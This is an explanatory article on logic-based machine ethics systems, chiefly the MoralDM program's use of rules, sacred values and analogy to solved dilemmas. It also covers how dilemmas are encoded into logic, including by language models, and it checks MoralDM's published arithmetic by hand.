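# Analogical reuse of solved cases in logic-based machine ethics systems

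## Rules, solved cases and the dilemmas used to test them

Machine ethics is a fairly small branch of artificial intelligence research that draws on computer science and moral philosophy and tries to build moral considerations into the decisions of programs and robots. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 systems that had been built or described in enough detail to build. They searched only for what the philosopher James Moor called explicit ethical agents, which reach decisions using moral premises that a reader can find in their programming or reasoning. An autopilot may be safe because its designers made it safe, but it isn't an explicit ethical agent if it contains no such premises.

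One way to write such premises down is in logic. A logic-based moral reasoner has a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and rules, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from them. A very small one might hold three lines:

```
borrowed(ana, ladder, ben)
asked_back(ben, ladder)
must_return(X, T, Y)  if  borrowed(X, T, Y)  and  asked_back(Y, T)
```

The first two lines are facts: Ana borrowed a ladder from Ben, and Ben has asked for it back. The third is a rule, in which X, T and Y stand for any borrower, thing and owner. A user then enters a query, such as whether Ana must return the ladder to Ben. The program matches the query to the rule's conclusion, which fixes X as Ana, T as the ladder and Y as Ben. It finds both of the rule's conditions among its facts and derives the answer yes. The main attraction of the method is that anyone who doubts the answer can inspect the facts and the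 rule that produced it.

Suppose that a flood carries the ladder away before Ben asks for it. No rule covers lost property, so the program can't derive whether Ana owes him a new one. A programmer can add a rule about losses, then another for losses that were the borrower's fault, then another for borrowers who cannot pay. Some gaps are harder to notice. If Ben is drunk and wants the ladder so that he can climb onto his roof, the original rule still applies, and the program concludes that Ana should return it, which few people would endorse. A person has to think of and write another rule for every unforeseen kind of situation.

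The program can also use solved cases, which are dilemmas stored with the decisions someone reached in them. Suppose it has stored the case of a borrowed bicycle that burned in a fire, with the decision that the borrower should replace it. The ladder story also involves a loan, an accident and an owner who suffered a loss. The program can match the bicycle to the ladder and the fire to the flood, then apply the decision to Ana without any rule about lost property. MoralDM, a program that researchers at Northwestern University first described in 2008, combines analogies to solved dilemmas with first-principles rules, which are written by hand and derive a decision from the facts of a dilemma alone. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008), Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues concede that their rules "are not complete", given how widely moral situations vary, and argue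 for adding analogy on that basis.

### How common the two approaches are

Logic is still a standard tool in machine ethics, while reasoning from stored cases has become rare. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), sorts about fifty works by the technique that produces the decision, with twenty-five under logic and two under case-based reasoning. Those two, from 1994 and 2003, describe programs that set out relevant considerations and leave a human reader to draw the conclusion. The survey calls case-based reasoning "noticeably outdated" and attributes its decline to machine learning, which also works from examples and seems to scale better.

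These counts are only a rough guide, because Zhong and colleagues aimed for a representative selection rather than a complete one. MoralDM, for example, appears in none of their tables. The figure of twenty-five also includes some logic-based contributions that stop at a formal description or a partial implementation, and nearly half of the surveyed papers that start from a stated ethical theory or set of rules report no evaluation. Cases are still used. The survey describes a 2024 elder-care robot by Ramanayake and Nallur that uses case-based reasoning and expert knowledge to judge when it may bend one of its own rules.

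Newer work still uses logic, often as one part of a larger system. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) takes an agent that learns from rewards and adds a module that reasons about moral obligations, based on the philosopher John Horty's account of moral reasons. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reviews systems that use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, and finds most of them conceptual, descriptive or unfinished.

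### The starvation dilemma and sacred values

The Northwestern group tested MoralDM on dilemmas from psychology experiments, one of which will serve as the example throughout. During a famine in Africa, trucks are carrying food to a refugee camp. Aircraft cannot be used. You learn that a second camp holds more refugees. If you redirect the trucks there, you will save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp will die as a result. Do you redirect the trucks?

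A utilitarian, who chooses whatever has the best overall outcome, would order the convoy rerouted because 900 more people would survive. Most participants left it on its route. A second dilemma from the same experiments used smaller numbers. A road-safety program saves 50 lives a year in one area, and the money could save 200 a year in another, but the 50 would no longer be saved. Here too, most participants refused to move the money.

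Psychologists explain such answers partly by sacred values, also called protected values, which people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences. Tetlock (2000) defined them as values that a moral community treats as "possessing transcendental significance", so that even comparing them with secular goods is an offence. People who hold such a value often get angry when someone proposes a trade. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca proposed that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. Philosophers call a morality of such rules deontological. If human life is a sacred value in this sense, the rule forbids taking lives, however many other lives doing so would save.

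This makes the answers hard to model with ordinary decision theory, which adds up gains and losses. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a person with a sacred value behaves as if that value had infinite utility, because the person won't give it up for any amount of the competing good. The researchers doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. A program therefore needs another way to represent the refusal.

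Two regularities in people's answers give the modeller something more definite to aim at:

- Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm that comes from doing nothing over an equal or smaller harm that comes from acting. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias*, linked it to protected values, and the two psychologists replicated the correlation in a later review, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*. The review also has an argument for why the two should go together. A sacred value that prohibited omissions would amount to a command to act, and there is no end to the good one could be commanded to do. Absolute rules therefore mostly prohibit actions, and a person can satisfy a prohibition by standing still.
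- Reduced quantity sensitivity means that the numbers at stake move the decision less than they otherwise would. Baron and Spranca derived this from their theory: if the rule concerns the act, the size of the outcome should carry little weight.

The evidence for the second regularity is weaker. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) measured preferences in two ways and reproduced the earlier result with only one of them. They argue that how much people attend to consequences depends on where the situation directs their attention. Sacred values may also not be quite absolute in practice, since in one of Ritov and Baron's experiments some people were more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to secure a gain. A program that lowers its quantity sensitivity whenever a sacred value is present therefore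 follows a real finding, but the finding is less uniform than the program's rule.

### Acting on the threat or on the victim

The answer to a dilemma can change even when the numbers and values in it stay the same. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, wrote two versions of each of four dilemmas, with the same number of victims in both. In one version, the proposed action redirects or destroys the thing that threatens people, which they call the agent of harm. In the other, it moves or uses the person who will suffer, whom they call the patient.

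| Threat | Action on the agent of harm | Action on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| A train will hit a bus with 10 passengers | Switch the train to a side track where a bus with 2 passengers stands | Push the bus with 2 passengers into the train's path |
| A bomb will kill 9 restaurant guests | Throw the bomb onto the patio, where it kills 1 guest | Throw 1 guest onto the bomb |
| A virus will paralyse 4 patients | Redirect the virus into a room with 1 patient | Take bone marrow from 1 patient, whom the procedure paralyses |
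| A torpedo will hit a boat with 6 soldiers | Destroy the torpedo, which sinks a submarine with 3 soldiers | Order 3 soldiers to steer their boat into its path |

Fifty-six students at the University of Göttingen rated, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes), whether a person in the story should act. Each student read only one kind of version. In all four dilemmas the ratings leaned towards acting when the action targeted the threat and against acting when it targeted the victim, and the effect was large (standardized difference d = 1.71). Physical distance could explain the result in the bomb dilemma alone, because pushing a man onto a bomb is physically closer than killing a stranger on a patio, but other dilemmas kept the distance constant and gave nearly the same result. A second experiment with 123 students replicated the basic finding with the train dilemma.

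Waldmann and Dieterich call their explanation intervention myopia. They propose that people focus on whatever the action directly affects and compare what would happen to it with and without the action. If the action redirects a train, the train kills two people instead of ten, so the comparison includes all the victims. If the action instead moves the two bus passengers, people compare whether those two live or die and pay less attention to the other ten.

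Dehghani and colleagues incorporated this effect into MoralDM as a second influence on quantity sensitivity, besides sacred values. In the original result, people judge more by outcomes when the action affects the threat. *MoralDM*, a companion paper by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, summarises this finding with agent and patient swapped.

### What counts as a correct answer

The companion paper tested MoralDM on the four dilemmas in the table and on twelve from Ritov and Baron, which include the starvation and road-safety dilemmas. The paper counted a decision as correct when it matched the majority of participants' answer, so leaving the convoy on its route counted as correct. MoralDM scored four out of four on the first set and eleven out of twelve on the second.

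Such a score measures how well the program predicts people. Zhong and colleagues call this descriptive evaluation and contrast it with normative evaluation, which checks a system's behaviour against a stated ethical standard. A high descriptive score does not show that the majority was right, and some of the psychologists behind the research suspect that the majority is often wrong. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) suggest that people who treat harmful acts and harmful omissions differently often apply a useful rule of thumb to cases where it no longer serves its purpose. They compare this to a student who learns the area formula for a parallelogram and then applies it to a trapezoid. On that view, a program that reproduces this omission bias reproduces a mistake. The section on norms that differ between cultures covers whether a majority should set the standard and, if so, whose majority.

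For the first test set, the companion paper describes participants as choosing between the two versions of each dilemma, for instance between throwing the bomb and throwing the guest. But in Waldmann and Dieterich's experiment, each participant saw and rated only one version. The "majority answer" for those four dilemmas is therefore an inference from average ratings in two separate groups.

### The parts of MoralDM

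Dehghani's (2009) dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, presents MoralDM as a response to economic models of choice, which leave out cultural norms, religious beliefs and moral rules. The program's knowledge base includes 1.2 million facts from ResearchCyc, a large collection of everyday knowledge written in logic. A language system called EA NLU first translates a simplified English version of a dilemma into logic, with some help from a human operator. A set of rules then checks whether the dilemma involves a sacred value. Next, the order of magnitude module adds up the good and bad consequences of each choice and classifies the two totals as close together or far apart; a sacred value makes it more likely that they count as close. Two further modules use that result in parallel. The first-principles module applies hand-written rules, and the analogical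 module compares the dilemma with every solved case in the program's case library. If the modules agree, or only one reaches a decision, MoralDM reports that decision. If they disagree, the rules prevail, and if neither reaches a decision, the program has no answer. MoralDM can store each finished dilemma as a new solved case, so the range of dilemmas it can handle may grow without anyone writing another rule. Because the library starts out empty, the first decisions have to come from the rules.

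## Turning a written dilemma into logic

MoralDM's analogical module works on lists of logical statements, so whoever writes those statements largely determines which cases it can match. Suppose one programmer records the ladder loan as `borrowed(ana, ladder, ben)` and another records the bicycle loan as `lent(carl, bicycle, dora)`. Both statements describe loans, but a program that pairs statements by the names of their relations will not connect them, so it will not apply the decision about the bicycle to Ana's case. Vague names cause false matches. If both programmers wrote `involves(...)` for every kind of event, a loan would match a theft.

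Two programmers can easily agree on one word for loans, but moral dilemmas also involve famines, trains, viruses and factory closures. The Northwestern group took its basic vocabulary from ResearchCyc, the company Cycorp's collection of everyday knowledge. Dehghani and colleagues put the part they used at 1.2 million facts, and Dehghani put it at 1.4 million in his dissertation a year later. Two people can still use a shared vocabulary differently, which is one reason the group used MoralDM's language system, EA NLU, to write the statements. The cultural assumptions in ResearchCyc are covered in the section on norms.

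### From English to predicate calculus

Because EA NLU (Explanation Agent Natural Language Understanding) accepts only simplified English, the researchers first rewrote the starvation dilemma as four short sentences. The first describes the convoy and the famine. The next two are that 1,000 people in a second camp will die and that "you" can save them by ordering the convoy there. The last is "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp." The researchers left out the remark about aircraft. Readers of the original text also have to infer that the 1,000 people will die if you do nothing, so the rewriting includes some interpretation.

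A parser then analyses each sentence by combining single words into larger phrases. For each word, EA NLU looks up frames from ResearchCyc. A frame is a template that links the word to a concept and lists the roles to fill. For example, the frame for ordering someone to do something has roles for the person who gives the order, the person who receives it and the content of the order.

English sentences often allow several readings, so at this point a person has to choose. The interface displays the possible parses and frames, and the operator picks the intended ones. For example, "in" can express several relations, and the phrase "in the first refugee camp" could describe either the 100 people or their dying. The operator makes only small choices of this kind and, according to Dehghani, never has to sort out the larger formulas that EA NLU builds from the chosen pieces.

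To build those formulas, EA NLU links the sentences. It identifies "them" as the 1,000 people and marks the order as something that may happen. Since "you" could save people by giving an order, EA NLU infers that you have a choice between giving the order and doing nothing, an option the text never mentions. It then connects doing nothing to the deaths predicted in the second sentence.

The output is in predicate calculus, a standard logical notation. Each statement begins with the name of a relation, followed by the things it relates, and one statement can sit inside another. These are the central statements for the starvation dilemma, with EA NLU's long identifiers shortened:

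| Statement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `(isa choice1 SelectingSomething)` | Someone faces a choice. |
| `(choices choice1 order1)` | One option is to give the order. |
| `(choices choice1 inaction1)` | The other option is to do nothing. |
| `(causes-PropSit (chosenItem choice1 inaction1) die1)` | Choosing to do nothing leads to the deaths of the 1,000 people. |
| `(causes-PropSit (chosenItem choice1 order1) save1)` | Choosing to give the order leads to their rescue. |

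Further statements record who gives the order, how many people are in each group, and that the order causes the deaths of the 100. None of these statements marks death as bad. MoralDM gets that later from its knowledge base.

The full encoding in Dehghani's dissertation contains a mistake. It uses one identifier for the camp that holds the 1,000 people, the camp the convoy would go to and the camp where the 100 people die, but in the story the 100 die in the other camp. This probably didn't affect MoralDM's decision, because the program adds up deaths and rescues regardless of where they happen. It could still cause errors in a rule or an analogy that depended on who was where, and it is easy to miss in a list of several dozen statements.

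The dissertation also prints the encoding of a dilemma about jobs. Your office supports a plant with 50 workers, and you could move the money to a plant with 500 workers that will otherwise close. This encoding shares much of its structure with the one about trucks and refugees, despite the different subject. Both contain a choice with two options, a rescue that "you" carry out and a harm that the same action causes. A program that compares relations can align these parts and match the order in the refugee dilemma to the transfer of money in this one.

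The two encodings also use different relations to link inaction to the harm it causes. In the starvation dilemma, the harm is an event, the dying, so EA NLU uses `causes-PropSit`. In the jobs dilemma, the harm is a state of affairs, 500 people without work, so it uses `causes-PropProp`. A matcher that accepted only identical names would fail to pair the two statements.

### Tailorability

Researchers who write both the solved case and the new dilemma know which match they hope for, and they can choose relation names that produce it, perhaps without noticing. Dehghani and colleagues call this risk tailorability, the possibility that someone chose a representation to make a particular example work instead of following uniform, independently justified conventions. If an analogy succeeds for that reason, it is evidence of the researchers' ingenuity but only weak evidence of what the program can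 do.

EA NLU reduces the risk in several ways. It applies the same grammar and stock of concepts to every dilemma. Other projects have used it, including computer models of how people assign blame and revise their concepts, so its conventions don't serve only MoralDM. The operator also chooses among readings rather than composing formulas freely.

Researchers can still tailor the encoding, mostly through how they write the simplified English. The original jobs dilemma describes using funds to "support" the second plant and never uses the word "save", but the researchers' version includes the sentence "You can save them by transferring the financial support." EA NLU turns "save" into the concept `RescuingSomeone`, which also appears in the starvation encoding, so part of the likeness between the two cases comes from the rewriting. This may well have been innocent, since "save" is a natural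 word for a simple sentence. But the 2008 paper reports no test in which someone unfamiliar with the program rewrote the dilemmas, so it's hard to tell how much tailorability EA NLU removed.

EA NLU also couldn't translate every dilemma. It handled all eight in the paper's first experiment with the operator's help, but failed on eight of the twelve in the second, and the researchers encoded those eight by hand. MoralDM decided eleven of the twelve correctly in the second experiment, but the protection against tailorability covered only four of the twelve dilemmas.

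Hand editing continued in later work. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, tested an extended MoralDM on eight dilemmas that they had converted with EA NLU and then slightly modified. One change was to state that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die. Readers take this for granted, so writers leave it out, but the program cannot count the deaths without it. Readers would not dispute an edit like this, but a person has to notice the gap, and someone who knows what the program needs is likely to notice some gaps sooner than others.

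### Language models as translators

Large language models accept ordinary English and can write logic, so they could in principle replace both the simplified English and the operator. Published accuracy figures are hard to compare. GPT-4 scored about 52% on the FOLIO benchmark and about 80% on MALLS. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) finds faults in both measures. FOLIO's test checks whether a conclusion still has the right relation to a whole set of translated sentences, so one bad translation can lower the score as much as several. The MALLS measure can give full marks to a formula about at least one country when the correct formula is about every country.

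Brunello and colleagues divide the task into choosing a vocabulary and then writing a formula with it. The chat models they tested, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote formulas well when given the vocabulary. The choice of vocabulary matters more for analogy. A translator can render one of their examples, "Every country located in EU is an EU country," with separate relations for being a country and for being in the EU, or with a single relation for being a country in the EU. Both translations are acceptable, but a program that looks for shared relations will find less in common between them than it should.

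Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, trained models on sentences paired with formulas. Their best model translated 70% of sentences correctly when given a list of the predicates (names of properties or relations) to use. The list improved performance by 15–20%, and they concluded that choosing predicates was the main bottleneck. Models might learn to choose predicates poorly from this data, because its 49,950 formulas contain 62,981 different predicates, more than one per sentence.

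Legal text is closer to moral dilemmas than most of these sentences are. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from real non-disclosure agreements into logic, together with a claim about each clause. They told the models to use the same predicate for expressions with the same meaning and to write out any assumptions. A solver, a program that checks logical consistency, then determined whether each claim followed from its clause, contradicted it or did neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%.

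| Model | Correct answers through the solver | Unusable after three rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | 28.7% |

These percentages measure final answers, so a faulty translation that happened to give the right answer counts as a success. Stronger models have come out since, so accuracy may now be higher. The kinds of error are more informative than the percentages. Some models wrote code that wouldn't run. Some invented premises, such as permissions and obligations that weren't in the contract. Others left out assumptions that a reader would supply, much as EA NLU's output left out the deaths of the bus passengers. People also find it hard to tell an invented premise from a reasonable assumption. Two annotators who labelled the examples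 by strict logic agreed on 81% of them, and most of their disagreements were about whether the clause gave enough support for the claim.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to work through the logic themselves and report the answer. All five did better this way, and Claude reached 83%. But the models often reported answers that the solver did not produce from the same formulas, in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for Qwen. Such a system would lose the main attraction of logic, because its formulas would no longer explain its answers.

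The wording of the input also affects the errors. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that irrelevant additions to a text led to more malformed logic, while premises that contradict common knowledge led to more formulas with the wrong meaning. Psychologists' dilemmas often include details irrelevant to the decision, such as the ban on aircraft, which the Northwestern researchers removed by hand.

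Automatic repair mainly improves the form of a translation. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on material from a logic textbook and let them revise their work over several rounds. More of the output then compiled, meaning that it was well formed, but no more of it was correct. Using a second model as the judge is also risky, because it can overrate translations. In mathematics, *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a translation system that scored 97% when a language model checked its translations and 67% when people did.

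The hand-encoding bottleneck has therefore eased more for some steps than for others. A current model could probably do much of the parsing that EA NLU and its operator did, without simplified English, and ResearchCyc could supply the vocabulary, which models choose badly on their own. Someone would still have to check that the model used the same concepts from case to case and added the facts that the story leaves unstated, because analogy depends on both.

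No study appears to have measured how accurately language models translate moral dilemmas into logic. In the closest work, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) needed dilemmas to train a model to argue about moral questions. They had a language model extract 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and write each one as a premise and two duties. A solver then checked whether a person could fulfil either duty under the premise but not both, and 156 of the 185 passed. When a model invented dilemmas instead, 101 of the first 130 passed, and most of the failures had duties that a person could fulfil together.

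The test establishes, as intended, that the formulas describe a conflict, but it doesn't compare them with the novel. An encoding of the starvation dilemma would pass if it included a premise that the convoy can reach only one camp and a duty to feed each camp, regardless of how it represented the number of people at risk. It could pass even if it placed the 100 deaths in the wrong camp.

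## How the rules reach a decision

Once the starvation dilemma has been translated into logic, MoralDM can apply its rules to it. The Northwestern group published the formulas and many of the rules, so a reader can work the example by hand, but the result doesn't match the published one.

### Adding up the consequences

The order of magnitude module first finds the options and what each one causes or prevents. Dehghani lists six kinds of event that the knowledge base marks as bad: dying, starvation, extinction, deforestation, laying off employees and harming someone. Causing a bad event counts against an option, and preventing one counts in its favour. The reverse applies to good events. The module counts the people or things affected, gives each count a plus or minus sign, and adds up the results. Rerouting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, which gives 900. Leaving it on its route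 gives −900, presumably because 1,000 people die and 100 live.

These counts are unweighted, so a lost job counts against an option as much as a lost life. This matters little when a dilemma compares lives with lives or jobs with jobs. But if the choice were between saving ten jobs and saving one life, the option that saves the jobs would have the better total.

MoralDM detects sacred values using a separate list of ten entries. Each entry pairs a kind of thing with something that can happen to it, such as a person with dying, fish with extinction, a forest with deforestation or a factory worker with a layoff. The list closely follows the test dilemmas. The four dilemmas that the group took from Ritov and Baron for its first experiment concern refugees, species of fish, an old-growth forest and factory jobs. The rules did worse on values missing from the list. In the second experiment, they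 failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements because they could not establish that Israelis hold the land sacred.

### Comparing numbers coarsely

People give less weight to numbers when a sacred value is at stake, so the program needs a comparison with adjustable precision. The group took one from order-of-magnitude reasoning, a family of methods that relate quantities roughly, for instance as "close to" or "negligible with respect to" each other. Engineers use these methods when figures are incomplete or a physical system is very complex. In *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues explain the idea with an image from Raiman, who built an early system of this kind. A coarse balance stays level under a small difference in weight that would tip a finer one.

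Dague (1993), in *Numeric Reasoning with Relative Orders of Magnitude*, used four relations: close to, comparable to, negligible with respect to, and distant from. His version for real numbers has two adjustable parameters. The Northwestern group thought that this much detail suited engineering problems better than moral ones, and kept three relations and a single parameter, k, which can take any value from 0 to 1:

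```
A ≈ B   if   |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)     close to
A < B   if   |A| ≤ k × |B|                   greater than
A ≠ B   if   |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|)     distant from
```

The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored, and max picks the larger of the two sizes. In the first formula, two numbers are close if they differ by no more than k times the larger size. The numbers 80 and 100 differ by 20, so they are close if k is 0.3, which allows a difference of 30, and distant if k is 0.1, which allows only 10. A higher k therefore makes the program less sensitive to quantity.

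With only one parameter, the first and third formulas are exact opposites, so every pair of numbers is either close or distant. The middle relation overlaps with both, but it doesn't affect the decision because the later rules depend only on whether the utilities are distant or, in the rules' terms, have an order of magnitude difference.

MoralDM chooses a new k for each dilemma. It calculates a starting value from the two utilities, a and b, and then an adjustment, ε (epsilon):

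```
k = 1 − |a / b|
ε = k / (1 − k)     if k is less than ½
ε = (1 − k) / k     if k is ½ or more
```

The program adds ε to k if the dilemma involves a sacred value and subtracts ε if it doesn't. A further adjustment depends on how the action causes harm.

k starts at 0.2 because this puts the same two numbers, 80 and 100, on the boundary between close and distant. The allowance is then 20, exactly the difference between them, so a small change to k in either direction decides whether they count as close or distant. Dehghani describes this change, ε, as infinitesimal, but here it is 0.25. Subtracting it takes k to −0.05, below the permitted range.

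### Three decision types

The first-principles module receives the relation between the utilities and uses one of three decision types, which Dehghani and colleagues call methods:

| Sacred value? | Utilities distant? | Decision type | What it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Utilitarian | The option with the higher utility |
| Yes | Yes | Utilitarian-deontological | The option with the higher utility |
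| Yes | No | Pure deontological | The option that violates no sacred value |

Only the pure deontological type can go against the totals. The utilitarian-deontological type is there for dilemmas in which so much is at stake that the numbers should win despite a sacred value. (Dehghani later added a sacrificial type.)

Dehghani relates the scheme to work by the psychologist Elke Weber, who distinguishes several modes of decision making. In the calculation-based mode, people compare outcomes, while in the recognition-based mode they first identify what kind of situation they face, then apply a rule or follow an earlier case. MoralDM's sacred-value test performs this recognition step by determining whether the program should treat the dilemma as a moral one.

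The dissertation prints the chain of rules that decides the starvation dilemma. In this notation, `<==` means "if" and a question mark introduces a variable. As in the ladder example, the program works backward from a conclusion to its conditions. Here is the chain, with the spelling of one variable corrected:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(<== (makeDecision ?choice)` | MoralDM decides on an option if |
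| `(utilCalculation)` | it has compared the utilities |
| `(decisionMaker ?choice))` | and a decision type returns that option. |
| `(<== (decisionMaker ?choice)` | A decision type returns an option if |
| `(deontologicalChoice ?choice))` | the option is the deontological choice. |
| `(<== (deontologicalChoice ?choice)` | An option is the deontological choice if |
| `(pureDeontologicalChoice ?choice))` | the pure deontological rule selects it. |
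| `(<== (pureDeontologicalChoice ?choice)` | The pure deontological rule selects an option if |
| `(choices ?decision ?choice)` | the option belongs to this dilemma, |
| `(involvesSacredValue ?choice)` | it involves a sacred value, |
| `(notOrdersOfMagnitudeDifferent ?decision)` | the utilities are not distant |
| `(isInaction ?choice))` | and the option is to do nothing. |
| `(<== (involvesSacredValue ?choice)` | An option involves a sacred value if |
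| `(causes-PropSit (chosenItem ?select ?choice) ?consequence)` | choosing it has a consequence, |
| `(isa ?consequence ?typeOfConsequence)` | the consequence is an event of some kind, |
| `(relationInstanceMember objectOfStateChange ?consequence ?y)` | the event happens to the members of a group, |
| `(relationMemberInstance isa ?y ?typeOfY)` | those members are things of some kind |
| `(SacredValue ?typeOfY ?typeOfConsequence))` | and the list of sacred values pairs that kind of thing with that kind of event. |
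| `(SacredValue Person Dying)` | The list pairs people with dying. |

The fourth rule differs from the description of the pure deontological type, in which the program selects the option that violates no sacred value. The starvation dilemma has no such option, because people die either way. The printed rule still yields a decision because it requires inaction instead. It also requires that the selected option *involve* a sacred value. Doing nothing meets this requirement because it leads to the deaths of 1,000 people, so the program selects it.

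The rule does not check whether the other option would harm anyone. Suppose that sending the convoy to the second camp harmed nobody. Doing nothing would still be inaction that let 1,000 people die, so the rule would select it whenever the comparison put the utilities close together. Few people with a sacred value would agree with that choice. In Baron and Ritov's account of omission bias, people choose inaction in order to obey a prohibition, but MoralDM's rule selects inaction without checking whether acting is prohibited.

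The three decision types are also less exclusive than Dehghani intended. MoralDM's rules are not ranked by priority and return every answer that meets their conditions, so the conditions have to ensure that only one type applies. But they test each option separately, and the utilitarian rule accepts the option with the higher utility if *that option* involves no sacred value. In the starvation encoding, one relation connects choosing the order to a rescue, and a different relation connects the order to the 100 deaths. The sacred-value test in the chain doesn't cover the second relation, so it flags inaction but not the order. With only this test, the utilitarian rule could return the order while the deontological rule returned inaction. The dissertation's appendix has four more versions of the test, and the solved case stored for the jobs dilemma flags both options, so the working program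 probably flagged both here as well.

### The starvation dilemma by hand

All three accounts of the calculation, in the two papers and the dissertation, use the same numbers. The two utilities are 900 and −900. The starting value of k is 0 and ε is 1. Because people dying violates a sacred value, k rises to 1, the utilities count as close, and the pure deontological type leaves the convoy on its route. The printed formulas give something else:

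| Step | Published account | Result of the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Starting k | 0 | 1 − 900/900 = 0 |
| ε | 1 | 0/(1 − 0) = 0 |
| k after adding ε | 1 | 0 |
| Relation between the utilities | Close | Distant |
| Decision type | Pure deontological | Utilitarian-deontological |
| Decision | Leave the convoy | Reroute the convoy |

The first error is in ε. The formula gives 1 only when k is exactly ½ and gives 0 at k = 0, so the sacred value changes nothing.

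Correcting ε by hand isn't enough to make the utilities close. With k at 1, the highest permitted value, the allowance is 900, but the difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800. No permitted k can make a positive and a negative number close, because the difference between them is the sum of their sizes, which always exceeds the larger one.

Ignoring the minus sign doesn't help either. The program would then compare 900 with 900, which are close at every k, so the sacred value would again make no difference. But Dehghani and colleagues write that without a sacred value, the utilities would have been distant and k would have stayed at 0. By their own rule, the program should have subtracted ε in that case, bringing k to −1.

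The same thing happens in every dilemma of this form, because MoralDM counts the people whom one option saves as people whom the other option loses, which makes the two totals equal and opposite. The road-safety dilemma gives 150 and −150, and the jobs dilemma gives 450 and −450. In both, k starts at 0 and ε is 0. This method also counts everyone twice, so the utilities in the convoy dilemma are 1,800 apart, although rerouting the convoy leaves only 900 more people alive than doing nothing.

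The group clearly wanted the starting value to put the utilities on the boundary, a sacred value to tip them towards close, and the absence of one to tip them towards distant. The rules printed in the dissertation's appendix suggest how the program might have done this. They take one option at a time and compare the harm it does with the harm it prevents, so they never compare 900 with −900. For the order, the two values are −100 and 1,000. As printed, these also have opposite signs and come out distant, because they differ by 1,100 and the allowance is only about 1,011 even with ε added.

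If the program dropped the sign and compared 100 with 1,000, the method would work. The starting k would be 0.9 and ε about 0.11. With a sacred value, k would be about 1.01 and the allowance about 1,011, which is more than the difference of 900, so the numbers would be close. Without a sacred value, k would be about 0.79 and the allowance about 789, so the numbers would be distant. The only flaw is that k goes slightly above 1. The appendix omits the rules that calculate k and ε and refers readers to a code file for the complete set, so the working program may or may not have dropped the sign.

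When a sacred value raises k, even the repaired version is completely insensitive to quantity, whereas the psychologists reported only reduced sensitivity. For any two positive numbers, k starts at exactly the value that makes the allowance equal to their difference, so adding any ε makes them close. If rerouting the convoy saved a million people instead of 1,000, k would start at 0.9999, the sacred value would raise it, and 100 would count as close to 1,000,000. The program would then leave the convoy where it was.

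It would also leave the utilitarian-deontological type without a use, because that type requires both a sacred value and distant utilities. Lowering k once because of the causal structure would only cancel the increase and return the pair to the boundary, which the first formula counts as close. The papers give a starting value only for utilities that are already "comparable". A different starting value for very unequal utilities may give the utilitarian-deontological type a use, but someone would have to decide how unequal they must be, which the formulas were supposed to determine.

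We cannot tell from MoralDM's scores whether the arithmetic worked. Dehghani and colleagues report that in the dilemmas from Ritov and Baron, the majority rejected the option with the better total. A much simpler program that did nothing whenever it found a sacred value would have matched those majorities without using k. The group nevertheless argues that the computed relation was essential to the correct answers, because all their test dilemmas involved sacred values.

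### How the causes of harm change k

The last adjustment to k depends on whether the action affects the threat or the victim. To reproduce the effect Waldmann and Dieterich found, MoralDM should lower k for actions on the threat, which makes the system more sensitive to quantity, and raise k for actions on the victim.

The program also distinguishes direct from indirect harm. This resembles the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in Catholic theology. On one common reading, the doctrine permits harm as a foreseen side effect of a good action but forbids it as a means. According to Dehghani's summary of the psychology, people attend less to quantities when their action causes harm directly, so indirect harm should lower k.

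The group's texts disagree about both adjustments. The table shows how sensitive to quantity each one makes the program:

| Text | Action on the threat | Action on the victim | Indirect harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the psychology | More | Less | More |
| Dehghani and colleagues, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* | Less | More | More |
| Dehghani and colleagues, *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* | Less | More | Less |
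| Dehghani, procedure in the main text | More | Less | Less |
| Dehghani, rules in the appendix | No separate rule | Less | More |

The programs described in the two papers contradict the psychological finding about threats and victims. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* reports the finding correctly but describes a program that does the opposite. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* reports the finding backwards, and its program follows that error. The dissertation repeats the error in its background chapter, but its procedure and code match the finding.

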